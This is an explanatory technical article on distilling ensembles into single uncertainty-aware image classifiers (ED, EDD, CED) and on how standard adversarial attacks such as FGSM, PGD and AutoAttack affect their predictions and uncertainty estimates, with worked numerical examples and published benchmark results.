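# Distilled uncertainty-aware classifiers under adversarial attack

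## What is a distilled uncertainty-aware classifier, and what does it mean to attack one?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A distilled uncertainty-aware classifier is a single neural network that copies both the predictions of a group of networks (an ensemble) and the group's uncertainty about them. Disagreement among several networks is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong, but running all of them on every input multiplies the computation required. A single network that had learned both the predictions and the uncertainty would give the warning in one run.

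An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the output wrong. Attacks on an ordinary classifier target the predicted class. If a classifier also reports its uncertainty, an attacker can target that too, and someone may be relying on it to decide when to ignore the prediction. Researchers have studied attacks on neural networks for more than a decade, mostly with images. They have tested very few attacks directly on distilled classifiers, so we have to infer a good deal about them from single networks and ensembles.

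### Probabilities, confidence and entropy

A neural classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. Logits of 2 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. Scaling the logits by a positive factor changes the confidence but not the prediction. Logits of 20 and 0 give the same class a probability of almost exactly 1. Confidence therefore depends partly on the scale of the logits, and a high value does not prove that the prediction is well supported.

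Entropy summarises the whole list of probabilities in one number:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Measured with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and its maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten. High confidence usually goes with low entropy, but with more than two classes, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, a ten-class network that puts 0.5 on "cat" and 0.5 on "dog" has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693 nats. If it puts 0.5 on "cat" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, its confidence is still 0.5, but its entropy is 1.79 nats.

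### What an ensemble adds

A deep ensemble gives several lists of probabilities per input, where a single network gives one. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains M networks separately on the same data, five by default, and averages their probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. These differences were enough, and giving each network its own resampled portion of the data, an older way of making the networks differ, made the results worse.

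Having several predictions makes it possible to split the uncertainty in two. Write p̄ for the average of the members' predictions p₁ to p_M. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the usual formulas:

- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the mean
- aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), the mean of the entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

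Aleatoric uncertainty is the part attributed to the data. For example, a smudged digit may be either a 1 or a 7, and more training would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty is the part attributed to the model's limited knowledge, and the formula measures it by how much the members disagree. It cannot be negative, because the entropy of an average of several distributions is never below the average of their entropies.

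If one of two members predicts (0.9, 0.1) over two classes and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. Each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the aleatoric part is 0.325 nats and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.368. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the mean and the total stay the same, but the members agree, so the epistemic part is zero and all 0.693 nats are aleatoric.

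The epistemic term measures only disagreement between the ensemble's members, which is less than its name suggests. Disagreement is evidence that the prediction is unreliable, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is reliable, because networks that share an architecture and a training set can also share a mistake. If both members put 0.99 on the same wrong class, the total uncertainty is 0.056 nats and the epistemic part is zero.

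### One student in place of the ensemble

The idea of replacing an ensemble with one network is older than the interest in the ensemble's uncertainty. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of an ensemble in products with many users, where running every network took too much computation. They trained a single network, the student, on the probabilities that the ensemble, the teacher, gave to each example. In a speech recogniser, averaging ten networks raised the share of correctly classified sound frames from 58.9% to 61.1%, and the student reached 60.8%, which is more than four fifths of the gain. Wang and colleagues timed their models on the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each of the five ensemble members took 2.22 seconds and the student took 2.26 seconds, about a fifth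 of the ensemble's total.

Copying the average is enough for accuracy, but it loses the split between sources of uncertainty. In the two-class example, both ensembles have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so a student trained only on the mean gets the same target whether the members agree or disagree. It can learn the total uncertainty but not where it came from. Training on the mean alone is the simplest scheme, called ensemble distillation (ED). Two others also try to keep the spread of the members' predictions. In ensemble distribution distillation (EDD), the student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. In credal ensemble distillation (CED), it outputs a probability interval for each class, such as "between 0.6 and 0.9".

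For a credal student, total uncertainty means the highest entropy that the intervals allow, rather than the entropy of the mean. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Their mean is (0.75, 0.25), which has an entropy of 0.562 nats. The intervals run from 0.6 to 0.9 for the first class and from 0.1 to 0.4 for the second, and the most uncertain prediction inside them is (0.6, 0.4), with an entropy of 0.673 nats. The reported total is therefore a fifth higher for the same two members. For this kind of reason, Wang and colleagues warn against comparing uncertainty values directly across methods. One can still compare how each method ranks inputs from least to most uncertain.

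### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) groups attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning attacks tamper with training, while evasion attacks, the kind discussed here, alter only the inputs to the finished model. Anyone can ruin a classifier's output by replacing the whole image, so an evasion attack is meaningful only if the change is limited. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε.

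The budget depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation δ. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) test at the usual settings for CIFAR-10, which are 8/255 in the maximum norm and 128/255 in the Euclidean norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. These budgets allow different perturbations, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. But the Euclidean budget lets an attacker who changes only one colour value shift it by half its range, far more than the maximum-norm budget allows.

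A description of an attack must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the architecture and the weights. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to assume it is to test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the answers. "Gray-box" attacks cover the range in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

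An attacker who can't compute a perturbation on the target network can compute it on a substitute network and then use it on the target. This is called a transferred attack, and it often works because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports both direct and transferred attacks on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Perturbations computed on the network itself caused an error rate of 89.4%. Perturbations computed on a second network that had learned from both clean and attacked images (adversarial training) still caused an error rate of 40.9% on the first. The members of a distilled student's teacher are obvious substitutes for attacking the student, and the student can also serve as a substitute for the teacher.

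### How the standard attacks work

The attacker faces a maximisation problem. The loss L measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the true label y, and the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes it largest:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, in order to make the loss smaller. The attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input and climbs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

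x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Each pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small changes can do harm because there are so many of them. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n, so the total effect grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m.

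The 89.4% error rate above came from FGSM with a large budget of 0.25, though people could still read the digits easily. The network's average confidence was 97.6%. Such high confidence alongside so many errors is the main reason to ask whether a better measure of uncertainty would have flagged these inputs.

FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line as far as the edge of the budget, and in a deep network it need not. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

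xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection that pulls the result back inside the budget. For the maximum norm, this means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually begins from a random point inside the budget and can restart several times, keeping the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

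Anyone using PGD still has to choose the step size and the loss, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which removes that choice by combining four attacks: two self-adjusting versions of PGD; FAB, another white-box attack; and Square Attack, which uses only queries to the network, not gradients. An input counts as robust if it survives all four, and Croce and Hein propose the set as the minimum test for any new defence.

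Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial inputs, even though such inputs still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that many apparent defences relied on it.

The attacks described so far are label attacks, in which the attacker wants a wrong class. An uncertainty attack uses the same budget and projection but replaces the loss with the reported uncertainty, which the attacker maximizes or minimizes.

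### Staying right, and flagging what is wrong

A classifier can withstand an attack by keeping the right label, or by reporting high uncertainty when it gets the label wrong, so that whoever uses the output knows to set it aside. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, treat these as separate tasks with separate tests, which makes sense because a network could succeed at either one and fail at the other.

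The second aim is also ambiguous. Suppose the attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat and the classifier still answers "cat". Sournac and colleagues want the classifier to be confident here, since the answer is right, and to give high uncertainty only when a perturbation causes an error. Someone who wants to detect tampering would want high uncertainty in both cases. A confident "cat" is then a success for the first purpose and a miss for the second, so anyone reporting "detection under attack" has to state whether the uncertainty was meant to detect errors or tampering.

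Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a specified attack, measures the first aim. It is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack within the same budget might find errors that this one missed.

Several measures apply to the second. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration and accuracy are independent concerns. Calibration is also independent of how useful the uncertainty is for spotting errors. A two-class network that is right half the time and reports 0.5 on every input has a calibration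 error of zero, but its uncertainty can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well uncertainty ranks the inputs it should flag above the rest. It is the probability that a random input from the first group has higher uncertainty than a random input from the second. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The inputs to flag may be misclassified inputs, attacked inputs, or images of a kind the network never trained on, and AUROC can differ greatly among the three for the same network.

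Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), summarizes precision and recall across flagging thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of inputs needing a flag that got one. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of test inputs that need a flag, so the score is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which were the inputs to be flagged. One of their baselines, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Its epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 51.4%, about what guessing gives, and an AUPRC of 74.7%, which looks respectable only because house numbers made up most of the test.

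### Abstaining, and how to score it

In practice, people use uncertainty for selective classification, in which the system predicts when uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system predicts, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The most common summary is the area under this curve (AURC), where lower is better.

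Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to the few most confident errors. For example, if the most confident of five predictions is the only wrong one, the selective risk is 1 when the system accepts one prediction, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as it accepts more, and the average is 0.457. If the only error is the second most confident prediction instead, the average falls by 0.2, to 0.257. Moving the error from fourth place to fifth lowers the average only a quarter as much, from 0.09 to 0.04.

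Their remedy is to divide the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones. They call this the generalised risk, and the area under its curve is AUGRC. In the example each step down the ranking now lowers the average by the same 0.04. AUGRC is the average rate of silent failures, meaning errors that the system lets through, and for simple right-or-wrong scoring it follows from two familiar numbers:

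AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

where acc is the accuracy and AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates errors from correct answers. At an accuracy of 50%, which is a typical figure for a well-defended CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, random uncertainty gives an AUGRC of 0.25 and a perfect ranking gives 0.125. Even perfect uncertainty leaves a floor, because at full coverage the system has to accept its errors.

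The formula also helps show that real networks can improve on one aim while getting worse on the other. Sournac and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Both methods used single networks without distillation. With basic data augmentation on CIFAR-10, TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (52.9% against 51.6%) but worse AUGRC (12.8% against 12.3%). Higher accuracy with an unchanged ranking would have lowered AUGRC, so TRADES must have been worse at giving its errors high uncertainty. The gaps are small and rest on three training runs per method, but the same mismatch appeared elsewhere in the benchmark, and none of the established training methods was best on both measures.

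## What does a distilled classifier learn from its ensemble?

After the ensemble is trained, distillation runs it on a set of inputs, usually its training images, and the student learns to reproduce a summary of the members' predictions. ED, EDD and CED use different summaries, so their students can provide different information about uncertainty.

In the earlier two-class example, both ensembles have a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats. The members of the disagreeing ensemble predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats. In the agreeing ensemble, both members predict (0.5, 0.5), so the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

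### Copying the average

ED trains the student on the average prediction p̄. If the student predicts q, its loss on one input is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log qₖ = H(p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from p̄ and is zero only when the two are equal. H(p̄) doesn't depend on the student, so the student's loss is lowest when q equals the average, p̄. The student's total uncertainty is the entropy of its prediction, H(q), which should be 0.693 nats for both example ensembles because they share the target (0.5, 0.5).

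Many versions of ED add a term for the true label. A common choice, also used in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021), is to weight the teacher's prediction by 0.9 and the label by 0.1. If the first class is correct, the combined target in the example is (0.55, 0.45), so the student should end up slightly more confident than its teacher.

Most versions also use a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less extreme and preserves differences that the softmax would otherwise shrink. Suppose one member has logits of 10 and 0 and another has 6 and 0. Their probabilities for the first class differ by only 0.002 at T = 1, but by 0.065 at T = 2.5. Researchers have also tried high-temperature distillation as a defence against attacks.

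The teacher can be a single network instead of a deep ensemble, as in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015). The teacher's training algorithm adds random noise to every step, so the weights keep moving among settings that fit the data well. These settings are approximate samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data, and each one serves as an ensemble member. After each teacher step, the student takes one step towards matching the current member's prediction, so the whole ensemble does not need to be stored.

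This works because cross-entropy is linear in the target. A student that trains on (0.9, 0.1) half the time and (0.1, 0.9) the other half has the same average loss as one that always trains on (0.5, 0.5). Bayesian Dark Knowledge is therefore ED with a different teacher, and it loses the spread of the members in the same way. The student still keeps most of the teacher's accuracy. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 1.54%, the teacher 1.27% and the student 1.31%. *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (2020) later tested such students against adversarial attacks.

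One way to recover the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train the distilled classifier to also predict the aleatoric part, which is the average of the members' entropies. Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020) do this in *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*. In the example, this target is 0.325 nats for the disagreeing ensemble and 0.693 nats for the agreeing one. Subtracting it from the total uncertainty gives the epistemic part, with no assumption about how the members' predictions are distributed.

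### Copying the spread with a Dirichlet distribution

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (EDD; Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) treats each ensemble member's prediction as a separate random draw from a Dirichlet distribution and trains the student to output that distribution. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter αₖ for each class. The relative sizes of the parameters determine the mean, and their sum α₀, the concentration, determines how tightly the draws cluster around it. With two classes, Dir(100, 100) gives draws close to (0.5, 0.5), Dir(1, 1) makes every prediction equally likely, and parameters below 1 favour extreme predictions near (1, 0) and (0, 1).

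The student minimises the negative log-likelihood of the members' predictions:

L = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ln pₘₖ

Here pₘₖ is member m's probability for class k, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The last term rewards a Dirichlet with high density where the members' predictions lie, while the gamma terms stop it from having high density everywhere. The uncertainty formulas resemble those for the ensemble:

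- total uncertainty = H(α/α₀), the entropy of the Dirichlet's mean
- aleatoric uncertainty = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)], the average entropy of a draw
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. For the disagreeing ensemble, the loss is lowest at about Dir(0.65, 0.65), which is a low concentration. The total is 0.693 nats, as it should be, but the epistemic part is 0.26 nats instead of 0.368. Even a student that minimised its loss perfectly would understate the disagreement here, because a Dirichlet can't put all its probability on these two predictions.

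For the agreeing ensemble, the loss keeps falling as the concentration rises and never reaches a minimum, so the student's concentration depends on when training stops. This does little harm in the example because the epistemic uncertainty of Dir(100, 100) is already only 0.0025 nats.

The student computes its Dirichlet parameters from its logits zₖ as αₖ = exp(zₖ), so the Dirichlet's mean is the ordinary softmax of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the concentration but not the mean. The epistemic part of the uncertainty can therefore change while the predicted class, confidence and total uncertainty stay the same.

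EDD is harder to train than ED. At the start, the student's Dirichlet is concentrated near equal class probabilities, while the members' predicted probabilities on training images are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Malinin and colleagues therefore begin at a high temperature, which brings the two closer together, and lower it to 1 as training proceeds. They found this essential on image data. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, also show that when there are many classes, the unlikely ones produce larger gradients than the likely ones, so training mainly adjusts probabilities that hardly matter. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they couldn't get the original loss to begin converging.

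### Copying intervals or whole functions

CED replaces the Dirichlet with a probability interval for each class, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives it. The construction comes from Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*. Intervals don't pick out a class by themselves, so the method also computes a single prediction from them, called the intersection probability:

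p*ₖ = lowerₖ + β (upperₖ − lowerₖ), with β = (1 − Σₖ lowerₖ) / Σₖ (upperₖ − lowerₖ)

The weight β sets how far up its interval each class's probability lies. It is the same for every class and is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose three forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the chance of sun at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance of cloud at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. The intervals are 0.1–0.7, 0.1–0.6 and 0.2–0.7, so β is 0.375 and the intersection probability is about (0.33, 0.29, 0.39). The plain average, about (0.33, 0.30, 0.37), is close in this case but is a different target.

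A CED student for C classes has 2C + 1 outputs: C for the intersection probability, C for the interval lengths Δ, and one for β. Its loss has three parts:

L = −Σₖ p*ₖ log qₖ + Σₖ (Δₖ − Δ′ₖ)² + (β − β′)²

where q, Δ′ and β′ are the student's outputs. To recover its intervals, the student goes down from qₖ by β′Δ′ₖ and up by (1 − β′)Δ′ₖ, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any prediction within the intervals, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

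For the disagreeing ensemble, both classes get the interval [0.1, 0.9], with β = 0.5 and p* = (0.5, 0.5). The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats and the epistemic part is 0.368, which happens to equal the ensemble's own value. For the agreeing ensemble, each interval shrinks to the point 0.5, so the total is again 0.693 and the epistemic part is zero. The formula for β becomes 0/0, so an implementation needs a rule for this case, though real ensemble members rarely agree exactly.

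Perfect ED, EDD and CED students would therefore all give the same total uncertainty for both ensembles. EDD and CED preserve the disagreement, but the total alone doesn't show it. Other definitions of the total can avoid this. In their CED study, Wang and colleagues replaced entropy on a two-class medical task with the smaller of a class's upper probability bound and one minus its lower bound. This gives 0.9 for the disagreeing ensemble and 0.5 for the agreeing one.

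*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Gaussian distillation, a more recent method that works with logits. It treats each ensemble member as a random draw from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. The student outputs an average function and a set of functions that describe how members vary around it. Training alternates between estimating which random values correspond to each member and updating the student's weights. At test time, new members are drawn from the student, and the entropy of their average prediction is the total uncertainty. In the disagreeing ensemble, the gap between the two logits is 2.2 for one member and −2.2 for the other, so the fitted Gaussian has a mean gap of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.2. In the agreeing ensemble, the mean gap and standard deviation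 are both 0.

### How much of the ensemble survives

For the main tests of CED, Wang and colleagues trained 15 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10. They formed 15 different five-member ensembles from them and distilled a student of each type from every ensemble. EDD had an accuracy of only 74.56% when trained with the same settings as the other students, so they left that version out of the uncertainty comparison. The version in the table, "tuned EDD", uses the temperature schedule and varying learning rate of the original method.

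The last four columns give the AUROC for using total or epistemic uncertainty to separate ordinary CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) or from corrupted CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR10-C). CIFAR10-C includes 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. All values are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | SVHN, total | SVHN, epistemic | CIFAR10-C, total | CIFAR10-C, epistemic |
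|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 93.52 | 1.46 | 91.53 | 89.99 | 96.51 | 93.18 |
| Single network | 91.79 | 6.39 | 89.44 | – | 93.90 | – |
| ED | 92.18 | 6.85 | 91.07 | – | 94.71 | – |
| Tuned EDD | 91.13 | 3.84 | 90.96 | 90.94 | 95.45 | 93.83 |
| CED | 92.23 | 6.71 | 92.51 | 93.56 | 95.56 | 96.51 |

The CED student gained about a quarter of the ensemble's advantage in accuracy over a single network, much less than the four fifths in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment. Its calibration error of 6.71% was slightly higher than the single network's and more than four times the ensemble's. Tuned EDD was better calibrated than the other students but less accurate than a network trained without a teacher.

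CED's epistemic uncertainty was better than the ensemble's at detecting unusual images, scoring more than three points higher on both tests. On total uncertainty, CED beat the ensemble on house numbers but not on corrupted images. The differences among students are small compared with the variation between runs. On house numbers, CED led ED by 1.44 points, but CED's standard deviation was 1.96 points. The 15 ensembles also share members, so the runs are not fully independent.

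The ranking of the methods depends on the architecture. With ResNet18, tuned EDD and CED had almost the same accuracy (92.95% and 92.93%), and tuned EDD had the lower calibration error (2.75% against 4.82%). Plain ED had the highest scores for total uncertainty with this network, at 89.21% on house numbers and 96.91% on corrupted images, although CED was within half a point on both. With a pre-trained ResNet50, tuned EDD was unreliable, averaging 80.38% accuracy with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. CED's advantage is thus mostly in epistemic uncertainty, and someone who needs only total uncertainty may do about as well with ED.

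Adding members to the teacher ensemble improved its detection scores but had no clear effect on the scores of the CED and tuned EDD students. CED also did well at selective classification in the medical study, which tested it on lymph node tissue images from scanners not included in the training set. Wang and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and measured the area under the curve of accuracy on the rest, where higher is better. Using total uncertainty, CED scored 97.12% and the ensemble 96.61%.

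Good detection of corrupted images is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the student performs under attack. The corruptions in CIFAR10-C are the same for every network tested, while an attacker can use the student's own gradients to choose the most damaging perturbation.

### Is there a correct uncertainty to copy?

An ensemble gives the student a few predictions, which may not follow a Dirichlet distribution. In the credal wrapper paper, Wang and colleagues object that suitable Dirichlet targets are unavailable for training. They also cite a 2024 study by Juergens and colleagues, which found that evidential methods, a wider family of networks with Dirichlet outputs, often fail to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The objection seems weaker for EDD than for a network that learns its Dirichlet from class labels alone, since an EDD student is at least trained on several predictions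 for each input.

Still, the same predictions can lead to quite different Dirichlets. Ryabinin and colleagues avoid the trouble with many classes by first calculating a Dirichlet from the members' predictions and then training the student to match it. For the disagreeing ensemble, their formula gives a total concentration of 0.98, or 0.49 for each class. They add 1 to each parameter to make training more stable, so the target is Dir(1.49, 1.49). This target peaks at (0.5, 0.5), which neither member predicts, while the maximum-likelihood fit, Dir(0.65, 0.65), is lowest there. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.14 nats for the target and 0.26 for the maximum-likelihood fit, compared with 0.368 for the ensemble.

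Defenders of EDD reply that ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty matters more than matching the ensemble's exact values. Malinin and colleagues found that their students reported higher uncertainty than the ensemble on unfamiliar images, and they accept that the Dirichlet's poor fit makes calibration somewhat worse. But the students separated familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble, or better. Ryabinin and colleagues also aim to preserve the ranking and deliberately ignore details such as whether the members' predictions form several clusters.

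This reply is reasonable for selective classification, because one can choose the threshold on the student's own scale. It helps less if someone wants to interpret the number itself. The evidence for the reply also comes from natural differences between images, and an attacker may be able to find perturbations that change the ranking.

CED has a similar problem. Its intervals depend on the most extreme members, so one unusual network can determine their width, and adding a member can widen an interval but never narrow it. The student also learns its interval lengths from predictions made at a temperature of 2.5, while the ensemble uses a temperature of 1 at test time. Even a perfect student would therefore not reproduce the ensemble's test-time intervals.

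Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers have to judge estimates by how well they work in practice. They computed credal sets and ordinary ensemble statistics from the same predictions and compared them on 14 benchmarks. Neither was consistently better across uncertainty measures. The study did not test distilled students, but its results give little reason to think that either representation is the correct distillation target.

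### Agreement beyond the training images

A student's behavior under attack depends less on which summary it learned than on which inputs it learned it from. The loss compares the student and teacher only on the distillation inputs, so it does not penalize them for disagreeing on a slightly perturbed image. For a small perturbation δ, a network's output changes by roughly J(x)δ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input value. Gradient attacks exploit the student's J(x), which is not determined by matching the teacher's outputs at x.

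A student can agree perfectly with its teacher on the original image and still be easier or harder to attack. Suppose both have a logit gap of 2 in favour of the correct class, so both give that class a probability of 0.88. Within its budget, an attacker can reduce the teacher's gap by 0.25 and the student's by 2.5. The teacher then still gives the correct class a probability of 0.85, but the student gives it 0.38 and changes its prediction.

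A distilled classifier also learns little about disagreement from the training images. Large networks fit these images almost perfectly, so the ensemble members make nearly identical predictions on them, as Nam and colleagues found with CIFAR-10. Adding random Gaussian noise to the images made little difference. Most random directions in such a large space seem to hardly affect the members' outputs. Bayesian Dark Knowledge used this kind of noise on handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on pixel values that run up to about 2. Adjusted for scale, the budget in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on digits was about 500 times that standard deviation.

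Nam and colleagues chose their perturbations using a teacher's gradients. They took a random combination of one ensemble member's outputs and moved the image a small step in the direction that increased it most. This made the members disagree much more. Students trained on the perturbed images also matched the teacher's Jacobian more closely, while Gaussian noise brought no significant improvement over ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-100, the gradient-based perturbations raised student accuracy from 80.5% to 81.9%, close to the ensemble's 82.5%. These students had several subnetworks that shared most of their weights, so the gain may differ for a plain single network. Perturbations that made the teacher's predictions worse, as an attacker's would, lowered the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 93.3%, from 94.0% with no perturbation.

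More varied training inputs also help the student recognise unfamiliar data. On an artificial dataset of three spirals, Malinin and colleagues' EDD student had low epistemic uncertainty in some areas far from the training points, and adding the ensemble's predictions for points in a surrounding ring fixed this. With CIFAR-10, adding images from CIFAR-100 raised the student's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar scenes from 91.5% to 94.4%, compared with 94.5% for the ensemble. Park and colleagues prove that in Gaussian distillation, the student's error on a new input is at most its error at the nearest distillation input plus a constant times the distance between them. An attacked image is close to its original, but the constant may be large, so this bound does not guarantee that the student will agree with the ensemble on the attacked image.

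Even without an attack, a distilled student doesn't always agree with its ensemble. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled five-member ensembles on CIFAR-100 and tried many ways of varying the training images. In the best case, the student and the ensemble predicted the same class on 86% of test images. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much, so a good part of this agreement arises because accurate networks tend to give the same answers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%, in tests where the student had the same architecture as its teacher.

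Stanton and colleagues attribute the gap in agreement between student and ensemble mainly to the difficulty of the optimisation. A lack of capacity does not explain it, because a larger student agreed with the ensemble hardly any more. When the training images were heavily altered, for example by rotation or recolouring, the student matched the ensemble on only 80% to 90% of them. So although adding perturbed images to the distillation set gives the student the right targets near each image, the student may still fail to learn them.

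## What does an attack on the label do to confidence and total uncertainty?

A label attack aims only to change the predicted class, but it also changes the confidence and the total uncertainty. Total uncertainty has risen in some experiments and fallen in others, even though moving the input away from the training data might be expected to raise it. Much of the difference depends on how far the attack moves the input past the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest probability.

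### The logit gap

For a single network with two classes, total uncertainty is the entropy of the network's prediction. If g is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one, the correct class has probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The attacker tries to raise the loss, which is minus the logarithm of this probability. The entropy depends only on the absolute value of g.

| Logit gap | Probability of correct class | Loss | Entropy (nats) | Prediction |
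|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.19 | correct |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.693 | tie |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.31 | 0.58 | wrong |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.19 | wrong |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.04 | wrong |

Suppose the clean image has a gap of +3. A weak attack that brings the gap to 0 raises the entropy from 0.19 nats to the maximum of 0.693. A strong attack that brings the gap to −5 lowers the entropy to 0.04 nats, and the network is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one.

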